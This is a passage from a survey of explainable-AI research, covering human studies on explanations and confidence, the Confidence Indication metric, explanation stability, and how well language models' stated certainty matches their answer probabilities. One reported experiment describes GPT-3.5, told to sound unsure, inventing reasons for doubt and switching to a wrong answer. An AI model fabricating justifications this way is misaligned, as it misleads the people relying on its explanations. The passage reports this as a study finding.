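All three groups received feedback after each answer. The highlights brought no clear benefit, and every group did worse than the model alone. The large fall from 26.9% to 14.8% is based on few cases. At the model's usual error rate of about 11%, each group would have seen roughly 25 wrong predictions, so the fall amounts to about three answers.

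Some of the model's errors may not have been errors. In a follow-up using only predictions marked as wrong, one of the researchers rechecked 29 examples and changed the official answer for 11 of them. Participants in the follow-up knew that the model was probably wrong, and they often found the highlights useful for locating the relevant clause. The model had apparently identified the right evidence but predicted the wrong answer from it, and checking the evidence cannot detect that kind of error.

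The displayed confidence did not help much either. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues had calibrated it with temperature scaling but found no correlation between confidence and accuracy. Calibration does not guarantee such a correlation. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which predictions are wrong. The highlights therefore failed to improve on a weak baseline.

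*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports a similar result with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and 102 students judged whether its positive predictions were right. They judged the cases first with the person's details and the classifier's confidence, then again with SHAP values, a form of Shapley values, for each detail.

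Accuracy was 59% without the SHAP values and 61% with them. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. A second experiment, in which 57 participants judged predictions of school grades, also found no significant benefit.

The SHAP values affected how people reasoned. In the second experiment, one pupil's absences had a large SHAP value. Of the 29 participants who saw this value, 11 mentioned the absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw no SHAP values. In written reflections on the first experiment, the confidence score was the most common source of evidence after the person's details. Some groups used SHAP to correct the score. If a low score seemed to result from a detail that should have raised it, they treated the true probability as higher.

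In the best-known experiment with a confidence baseline, Bansal and colleagues had people classify the sentiment of beer and book reviews. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the classifier was 84% accurate, and participants saw its confidence either alone or with highlighted words. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to accept the classifier's decisions, including wrong ones, and did not significantly improve their performance compared with seeing confidence alone.

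Showing confidence also changes how much people rely on the classifier. In a claim-checking experiment by Sun, participants followed the system more often when its certainty was high, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they followed wrong advice. High confidence can therefore persuade people, as a convincing explanation can. Low confidence does not guarantee caution. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who saw uncertainty scores still agreed with wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses.

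An experiment that shows confidence only to the group with explanations cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing the confidence. If nobody sees the confidence, as in HIVE, an explanation may be credited with information that the confidence score could have given. An explanation is worth adding only if it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones that have similar confidence.

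Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested for this information without human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network, including some on X-rays from hospitals in another US city and in Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to a confidence-based error detector raised its AUROC by at most 0.011. For one network, the relationship between heatmap concentration and errors reversed on the Vietnamese X-rays, so adding the measure made the detector worse.

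The result undermines the rule that a prediction is trustworthy if its heatmap highlights a sensible place. A radiologist may still notice more in a heatmap than how much of it falls on the chest.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

In most recent experiments, explanations raised trust more reliably than they exposed errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than the AI prediction alone did.

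In some experiments, though, explanations did help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at identifying lung lesions. The radiologists followed more of the right predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

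Explanations may also work better when readers can compare them with the evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. Confidence did not strongly predict switching. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice, and suggests that they make flawed arguments easier to notice. It also warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

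Another approach is to give people arguments both for and against the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave science and mathematics problems to high-school graduates who could follow the material but mostly could not solve the problems. In each of five groups, 25 people judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. The rates below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's figures for overall accuracy and for right answers accepted.

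| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the full reasoning widened the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong answers just as much as the two-sided explanation did. Both made people accept more right answers, but only the two-sided explanation also made them accept fewer wrong ones. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 53% to 47% in wrong answers accepted amounts to about six judgements and needs a larger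 experiment to confirm it.

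## How is agreement between an explanation and output confidence measured?

Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive with a confidence of 0.55, and the explanation presents three words as strong evidence for that label. A reader would think the classifier was much surer than it was. Atanasova and colleagues designed their Confidence Indication score to detect this kind of mismatch. It uses the attributions to estimate the output confidence and measures how far off the estimates are.

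### Estimating confidence from attributions

For a task with two classes, the calculation has five steps.

1. The explanation method gives each word an attribution for each class.
2. For each word, subtract the attribution for the other class from the attribution for the predicted class.
3. Add up these differences over all the words. The total is the saliency distance, or SD.
4. Take a set of texts and their output confidences, and fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that converts SD into a number between 0 and 1.
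5. Use the curve to estimate the output confidence for other texts, and average the absolute errors.

In symbols, with a and b as the two numbers that the fitting step sets,

SD = Σ_j (attribution of word j for the predicted class − attribution of word j for the other class)

estimated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · SD)))

score = average of |output confidence − estimated confidence|

The score is an error, so lower is better.

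With more than two classes, each word has one difference for each rival class. Atanasova and colleagues take the largest, smallest and average of these differences for each word, then sum each of the three over the text. The regression uses all three totals.

### Why shuffled attributions can score perfectly

For example, a simple classifier could add up one number per word, with no bias (a constant added to every text's total). The numbers below are scores for the predicted class, "positive", minus scores for the other class, "negative".

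| Review | Contributions | SD | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "superb" 2.0, "moving" 1.2, "long" −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| B | "pleasant" 0.4, "charming" 0.5, "dull" −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

With two classes, the softmax gives review A a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−3.0)), or about 0.95, and review B a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. This is the regression formula with a = 0 and b = 1, so the regression can reproduce every output confidence exactly, with zero error.

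If the numbers in review A are shuffled so that "long" gets 2.0 and "superb" gets −0.2, the explanation wrongly presents "long" as the main reason for a positive label. The total is still 3.0, so the error is still zero. Assigning the whole 3.0 to the word "the" would also give an error of zero. A low error therefore cannot show that an explanation credits the right words.

Correct attributions can also have an error above zero. Suppose the classifier has a bias of 0.5 towards "positive". The words in one review add up to 2.5 in favour of "positive", and the words in another add up to 2.5 in favour of "negative". SD is 2.5 for both, but the bias raises the first total to 3.0 and lowers the second to 2.0, so the output confidences are 0.95 and 0.88. A curve that predicts confidence from SD gives both reviews the same value, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

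A similar problem arises with three classes. Suppose a text has two words, and each puts the predicted class 5 points ahead of one rival and 0.5 ahead of the other. If the 5-point leads are over different rivals, the predicted class leads both by 5.5 in total, and the confidence is 0.99. If they are over the same rival, the predicted class leads that rival by 10 and the other by 1, and the confidence is 0.73. The regression gets the same three totals in both cases (10, 1 and 5.5), so it predicts the same confidence for both.

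As with the guitar patches, a reader may never see the numbers behind the display. If all the contributions in review A were ten times smaller, the output confidence would be 0.57, but a display that always gives the top word the strongest colour would look the same.

### What the experiment found

Atanasova and colleagues used three collections of texts. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are film reviews, averaging 835 tokens, and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each collection they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads a text in order and carries information forward) and BERT, which uses the Transformer design behind today's language models. They averaged the results over five copies of each network, trained from different random starting points.

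The Transformer's confidence was nearly always very high, so a low error was easy to get. If 95 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and the other five have 0.55, a regression that ignores the attributions and always outputs 0.93 has an average error of only 0.038. Atanasova and colleagues found that their regression's predictions did tend towards the average. They therefore reran the test after up-sampling the regression's training data, repeating low-confidence texts until each confidence interval, such as 0.5 to 0.6, had as many texts as the fullest one.

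The table gives the average errors on e-SNLI for five of the methods. LIME's figures for the Transformer are from Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which includes the study and also uses agreement with confidence as a signal for training explanations.

| Attribution method | Transformer | Transformer, up-sampled | Convolutional | Convolutional, up-sampled | LSTM | LSTM, up-sampled |
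|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.068 | 0.136 | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.071 | 0.158 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.118 | 0.131 |
| Occlusion | 0.074 | 0.224 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.147 | 0.172 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 0.079 | 0.242 | 0.110 | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.193 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.078 | 0.269 | 0.137 | 0.220 | 0.163 | 0.195 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.276 | – | – | – | – |

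The study gives only one row of results for random attributions and does not name the network that produced it. On e-SNLI, the random error of 0.087 is lower than the error of every method on the convolutional network and the LSTM. Random numbers contain no information about confidence, so they are very unlikely to have beaten every real method, and the figure almost certainly comes from the Transformer. On the film reviews, though, the random row matches the convolutional network. Comparing the random row with all three networks would therefore make some methods look worse than random when they are not.

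For the Transformer on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling had an error of 0.071, 18% lower than the 0.087 for random attributions. After up-sampling, its error was 0.158, 43% lower than the 0.276 for random attributions. LIME did slightly better in both tests, but its lead after up-sampling was smaller than the variation between the five copies of the network.

The random error probably rose to 0.276 because up-sampling changed only the regression's training data. A regression with no useful information would have learned to predict about 0.62, roughly the middle of the balanced data, while the classifier's average confidence on the test texts was still about 0.90. The worst random error after up-sampling was 0.377, which also fits a constant prediction of 0.62 for a text the classifier labeled with almost 1.0 confidence.

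Shapley sampling's worst error was larger, at 0.437. A regression on informative inputs gives more varied estimates, a few of which are badly wrong. The attributions indicate confidence fairly well on average but can be very misleading about a single text.

The errors also cannot be used to rank the three networks. Shapley sampling had its lowest error on the Transformer before up-sampling and its highest there afterwards. The low error before up-sampling mainly reflects how little the Transformer's confidence varied.

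### Why methods based on changes in confidence do best

Atanasova and colleagues report that Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion generally estimated confidence best. They consider this unsurprising because all three methods change the input and record how the confidence changes.

The link is closest for Shapley values, which by definition add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for a blank one. If the output is a probability and a two-class classifier gives each class 0.5 for a blank text, SD is 2 · (confidence − 0.5), apart from sampling error. SD is then the output confidence on a different scale: 0.9 for a prediction made at 0.95, and 0.1 for one made at 0.55. LIME's weights have a similar property, as in the guitar example.

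Occlusion scores need not sum to any particular value, because the method deletes one word at a time. Suppose a word contributes 2 points to the predicted class's score. If that class leads by 6 points, deleting the word lowers its probability from 0.998 to 0.982. If it leads by 1 point, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop about 30 times as large. A very confident prediction can therefore have tiny occlusion scores, particularly if several words each provide enough evidence for it. This may be why occlusion did much worse than Shapley sampling on the Transformer after up-sampling.

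A comparison on the film reviews shows how much adding up matters. The paper describes this task as having three classes, but the scores of its untrained networks fit two. The best method for the convolutional network was gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by the gradient at that point. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the method gives several values per word. Atanasova and colleagues tried combining these by averaging them and by taking their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

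The error on the film reviews was 0.071 with averaging and 0.130 with the L2 norm, the same as for random attributions. The network and gradients were identical, but averaging keeps the signs of the values, while the L2 norm removes them. With their signs, the values can still add up to something close to the class score. In a network of this type without biases, they would add up to it exactly. Averaging generally did worse in the study's other tests, including those for faithfulness, so its lower error here reflects the arithmetic of the score.

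LIME and occlusion did hardly better than random on the same reviews, with errors of 0.128 and 0.130. Deleting one word from a review of several hundred words barely changes the output, and LIME would need a great many samples to estimate a weight for every word.

### Words that pull confidence down

The total also doesn't show why confidence is low. Review B above has a confidence of 0.55 because "dull" cancels out most of the positive evidence. A review with contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0 would also have a confidence of 0.55, but because it contains almost no evidence. Atanasova and colleagues reasoned that an unsure classifier has found no strong sign of any class, which describes only the second review. Their score doesn't distinguish the two reviews, although a reader would want to know about "dull".

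Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, propose listing the words that lower the confidence, which they call uncertain words, next to those that support the prediction. In their example, a classifier correctly labels a review positive with 69% confidence. Removing "dreadful" and "hard", the two words with the most negative attributions, raises its confidence to 93%.

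The method uses existing kinds of attribution. One version uses occlusion, and the other uses Shapley sampling with 200 samples per word. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network, with film reviews, toxic comments and tweets by US senators. They first calibrated the networks with temperature scaling.

Deleting the words with the most negative scores (ten for the film reviews, five for the shorter texts) raised the average confidence, and deleting words chosen by Shapley sampling raised it more than deleting those chosen by occlusion. In the film reviews, many of the uncertain words were ordinary evidence for the opposite label, such as "great" in a review that the network classified as negative. Others were negations such as "not" and "no", which hardly ever appeared among the words supporting a prediction.

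Their chart compares confidence after these deletions with the original confidence, but not with confidence after deleting random words. That comparison would be useful because a rise in confidence does not prove that the deleted word was evidence for the other class. They mention earlier work by Feng and colleagues, which found that confidence can rise as more of the input is removed, even when too little remains to justify the prediction.

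In one task, crowd workers guessed the predicted label from the highlighted supporting words. In a second, they judged whether removing the uncertain words would raise the model's confidence. They were right more often in the second task in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the three exceptions involved the senators' tweets. For example, for BERT on film reviews with Shapley sampling, they were right 67.5% of the time about labels and 87.5% of the time about changes in confidence.

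The paper concludes that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of labels, but the two tasks are too different to support this. The method chooses uncertain words because their removal tends to raise confidence, so a worker who always answered "yes" would probably do well. The clearer evidence that the extra words are worth showing is that 71% of workers wanted to see them.

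### A guaranteed minimum confidence

Confidence Indication requires a number for every word, so it cannot score a rationale, which only lists evidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) proposes a different measure for such explanations. It starts from abductive explanations, which are sets of input features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other features are. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee.

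The guarantee covers the class but not the confidence. Chagas and colleagues therefore define an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the classifier's lowest confidence for any input that fits the explanation. Their small example classifies irises with two decision trees, whose outputs add up to a score. A flower with a negative score is classified as Iris setosa. For one flower, the explanation is just "petal width 1.9". With that width, the second tree always contributes −2, while the first contributes −3 or −1 depending on the petal length, so the total is −5 or −3. A total of −3 corresponds to the lower confidence, 95.26%, so every flower with this petal width is classified as setosa with at least that confidence.

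A program called a solver finds the worst case by searching all the inputs that fit the explanation. To get a stronger guarantee, the algorithm starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time. It removes a feature for good only if the worst case stays above a chosen threshold.

Chagas and colleagues tested this on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table covers one of the two classes in each dataset, with 100 explained inputs per class. The stricter explanations had to guarantee at least 75% of the input's own class score.

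| Dataset | Average output confidence | Guarantee of ordinary explanations | Features listed | Guarantee of stricter explanations | Features listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

On Spambase, the classifier had an average confidence of 0.92 in these predictions, but the features in an ordinary explanation guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52, barely above chance. Adding about six of the dataset's 57 features raised the guarantee to 0.89. For between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class, a stronger guarantee was available with the same number of features.

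This measure is much harder to satisfy by accident than Confidence Indication, because replacing a listed feature with an irrelevant one would normally break the guarantee, whereas shuffling attributions leaves their total unchanged. However, the worst case may be a combination of values that never occurs in practice, which would make the guarantee look too weak. Chagas and colleagues expect the approach to work for other classifiers that give confidence scores, but they tested only boosted trees with at most 57 features. Searching every possible input to a large neural network that processes text would be far harder.

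### Do confident predictions have better explanations?

A reader might also trust an explanation more when the classifier is confident. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this for typed decision models. These models take a text, a question and a list of possible answers described in words, and return a probability for each answer. One of them, Laya, has public weights and comes in several versions. The test texts were short requests in Portuguese and English, each with five possible descriptions of what the user wanted.

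For each decision, Brom and Weigang ranked the words by occlusion, deleted them in that order, and tracked the probability of the chosen answer as a fraction of its original value. Unlike with AOPC, a smaller area under this deletion curve means a better ranking. In all four combinations of model and language, the fraction fell faster when words were deleted in occlusion order than in random order, so the explanations were informative on average.

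One measure of agreement is the rank correlation between a decision's probability and the area under its deletion curve. A positive correlation means that more confident decisions tend to have worse explanations.

| Version of Laya | Requests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, with extra training on similar requests | Portuguese | +0.25 |
| Multilingual | Portuguese | −0.38 |
| Multilingual | English | −0.13 |
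| English | English | +0.09 |

High confidence went with better explanations in two of the four cases and worse ones in the other two. The correlation changed sign after extra training of the same model on the same language. Random variation is unlikely to explain the different signs, because with about 1,000 requests in each test, chance would rarely produce a correlation further from zero than 0.06. In the same audit, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96.

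Some of the correlation may come from how the curve is calculated. If the chosen answer still has a probability of 0.2 after every word is deleted, the curve ends at 0.21 (0.2/0.95) for a decision made at 0.95 but at 0.40 (0.2/0.50) for one made at 0.50, which makes the confident decision's explanation look better. Extra training could have the opposite effect, because if a model is confident without any words, the curve stays high whatever order one deletes them in. The two versions of Laya with extra training had learned which requests were common. In a harder version of the task, they picked the right answer for 44% and 37% of items when the request was blank, while guessing would give 20%.

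An explanation can also be unreliable because it changes from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in classifiers for tabular data, such as loan applications. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by replacing missing features with values from a sample of other cases, so a different sample can give a different explanation. The researchers ran SHAP five times for each input on the same classifier, with 100 cases in each sample.

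In one example, a classifier refuses a loan with high confidence. The first run gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main features, while another gives savings, checking account and credit history. An applicant trying to improve their chances would act differently depending on which list they received.

The most important feature changed between runs much more often on some datasets than on others. On a large credit dataset, with a Transformer adapted to tables, it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

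Hwang and colleagues then compared predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations. But the rankings for confident predictions sometimes differed as much as randomly scrambled rankings, or more. On the large credit dataset, several classifiers had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. The researchers suggest that this happens when several features contribute almost equally, because a slight change in the numbers can then reorder them.

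Confidence Indication would probably not detect this instability. In each run, the SHAP values add up to the classifier's output minus its average output over the sampled cases. If that average is similar in two runs, the totals are similar too, so both explanations of the refused loan would get almost the same score.

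## Do written explanations sound as sure as the model is?

A written explanation has no attributions to add up, so Confidence Indication cannot score it. Readers have to judge from the wording how sure the classifier was. That wording may have little to do with the classifier's probabilities, as with the X-ray explanations whose tone came from radiologists' reports.

Suppose a language model labels a film review positive and explains, "The superb cast clearly makes this a positive review." Four different numbers could describe how sure that is:

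- The answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the token for "positive", such as 0.55. This is its output confidence.
- The stated certainty is the model's reply when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%".
- The conveyed certainty is how likely a reader of the explanation thinks it is that the label is right, such as 85%.
- The stability of the explanation is how often the model gives the same reasons when asked again, such as six times out of ten.

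A confidence check on a written explanation should compare how certain the explanation sounds to readers with the probability the model assigns to its answer. Measuring how certain it sounds requires human readers, so many studies use the stated certainty instead.

### Stated certainty and answer probability

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) call the agreement between these two numbers confidence-probability alignment. They measured it on multiple-choice questions in four steps.

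1. The model answers with the letter of an option. Several tokens can stand for one option, such as "B" and "b", so the researchers take the most probable token for each.
2. They divide the chosen option's probability by the sum over all the options. The result is the answer probability.
3. A second prompt shows the model the question, the options and the answer, which it attributes to "a language model". The model rates its certainty on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which the researchers convert to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.
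4. They rank the n answers once by probability and once by stated certainty, and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d_i is the difference between the two ranks of answer i. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The formula is exact only when there are no ties, but a six-step scale makes ties unavoidable.

| Model | Correlation, range over five sets of questions |
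|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training and human feedback | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

The two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, sometimes failed to pick a level of certainty. All six models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

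A rank correlation also ignores the level of confidence. If three answers have probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and the model rates them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is 1, although the stated certainty is far too low each time. A confidence check needs to measure the gap between stated certainty and probability as well as compare their order.

The second prompt produces a new judgement, which may differ from the first for good reasons. When asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 answered "school" with a probability of 0.99, then rated itself "not certain". The question has no single right answer, so the low rating seems more sensible than the high probability.

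The wording of the second prompt matters too. Kumar and colleagues report that their full prompt, with the verbal scale, the list of options and the third-person framing, gave the best alignment. In their GPT-3 test, however, it gave the best alignment on only two of the five question sets. Its average correlation across all five was 0.31, the same as for a plain numerical scale.

### Measurements on newer models

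Results from 2026 are no better. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little to no correlation between stated certainty and token probabilities in machine translation, though it tested only two older open models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from the model's internal confidence to the user. Prompts that encouraged a more confident attitude raised stated confidence but did not make it track the probabilities more closely.

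In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave small open multimodal models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer, a task close to the evidence check. When the tables were shown as images, Molmo2 was right 34% of the time, but its stated certainty averaged 96% and its internal confidence, based on token probabilities, averaged 46%. Other models stated less certainty than their internal confidence. With tables in a plain text format and a worked example in the prompt, Qwen3-VL's stated certainty averaged 53% and its internal confidence 77%.

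Alqurnawi and colleagues scored each kind of confidence as 1 minus its average squared distance from accuracy. Across the three table formats, the average score was between 0.56 and 0.60 for internal confidence and between 0.50 and 0.62 for stated certainty. A model that always reported 50% would score at least 0.75, so neither kind of confidence was a useful guide to whether a citation was right.

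*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares the stated confidence of leading companies' models with whether their answers were correct, rather than with answer probability. Six models matched answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. Claude Fable 5 was the only one that stated higher confidence when it was right, and the difference was slight (a correlation of 0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no clear relationship. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, so stated confidence depended more on the model than on whether the answer was right. This is one unusual task, and stated confidence may be more informative on ordinary classification.

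### Asking for the explanation again

A model can also state how sure it is of its explanation, as opposed to its answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) tested this with GPT models on three sets of mathematical word problems and two sets of common-sense questions. The models explained their answers by either listing the most important words in the question or reasoning step by step, and rated their confidence in the explanation from 0 to 100%. The stated confidence was almost always 100%, with an average of 94.46%, so readers could not use it to decide which explanations to trust.

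As an alternative, Tanneru and colleagues measured stability. They asked each question in ten paraphrased forms, or asked the same question five times with a setting that makes the output more random. Their score is the average agreement between these N new explanations and the original:

stability = (1/N) Σ_i agreement(new explanation i, original explanation)

For lists of words, agreement is the share of the top three words that keep the same rank. For step-by-step reasoning, an entailment model decides which steps match:

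agreement(a, b) = (steps of a that match a step of b + steps of b that match a step of a) / (all steps of a and b)

If one explanation has three steps and the other has two, the agreement is (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8, when two of the first explanation's steps and both of the second's have a match in the other.

Tanneru and colleagues then compared stability with faithfulness. For step-by-step reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model to answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step or two, the later steps probably did not produce it. Datasets with more stable explanations also had more faithful ones, and four of the five datasets fit this trend. With only five datasets, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and differences in difficulty between the datasets could affect both scores.

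The relationship also held for the word lists, but partly because the faithfulness and stability tests measure similar things. The faithfulness test replaced important words with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation gave the replacements the same ranks. The stability score measures whether the ranks stay the same when the question is reworded, so the two scores should be correlated whatever the model's real reasons are.

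The paper also concludes that correct answers have more stable explanations. Its significance tests only partly support this, since four of the ten comparisons for InstructGPT were significant but none of the ten for GPT-3.5 were. A more basic problem with measuring stability is that a model that gives the same stock justification every time would get a perfect score, whether or not it used that justification to reach its answers.

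### How wording and length affect readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured how certain a language model's explanations sound to readers. Without seeing the model's own confidence, 301 participants each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

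GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and the researchers used the probability each model assigned to its chosen letter as its confidence. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. They selected questions from the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

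In the first experiment, people who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. The models had to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. They wrote a long explanation, a short one or only the statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The statements of certainty alone had about nine.

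For all three models, "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates and "I am sure" raised them. People also trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long explanations more than short ones. The extra text did not help them judge the answers, since their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

The instructions sometimes changed the content of an explanation as well as its tone. In one question, about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, the right answer was A, velocity. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure of A, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities and that the correct answer was D. A model that must sound doubtful may invent reasons for doubt, and these reasons would also need to be checked against the evidence.

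Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound too sure. Companies train language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already committed to an answer may also write whatever text best fits that answer.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The obvious remedy is to choose the wording according to the model's confidence p, with two thresholds:

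- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

The best thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE, lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better).

| Model | Readers' ECE, default wording | Readers' ECE, matched wording | Model's own ECE | Readers' AUROC, default wording | Readers' AUROC, matched wording | Model's own AUROC |
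|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.154 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

The matched wording closed one third to two thirds of the AUROC gap between readers and models. With GPT-4o mini, readers became better calibrated than the model, which tended to be underconfident.

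However, Steyvers and colleagues simulated matched wording by filtering the answers from the second experiment, rather than testing it in a new one. They kept an estimate only if the participant had seen the wording that the rule would have chosen, which would leave roughly a third of the estimates.

They also chose the thresholds that worked best on these same estimates, which makes the results look somewhat too good. But the benefit does not depend entirely on that choice, because averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both still better than with default explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar after the same kind of filtering.

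A live test could turn out differently, because the wording in the second experiment was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People who used a system every day whose wording matched the model's confidence might learn that "not sure" was a useful warning and rely on it more. The warning's usefulness would also depend on how well calibrated the model was.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning would be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or consult a colleague.

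### Scoring the wording without readers

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a score that compares wording with confidence sentence by sentence. For a response with L sentences,

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ_l |decisiveness of sentence l − model's confidence in sentence l|

Decisiveness is how sure a sentence sounds to people, from 0 to 1. Suppose an explanation has two sentences. "The film is clearly a success" has a decisiveness of 1.0, but the model's confidence in it is 0.55. "The reviewer may have liked the cast" has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.6. The differences are 0.45 and 0.10, so F is about 0.73.

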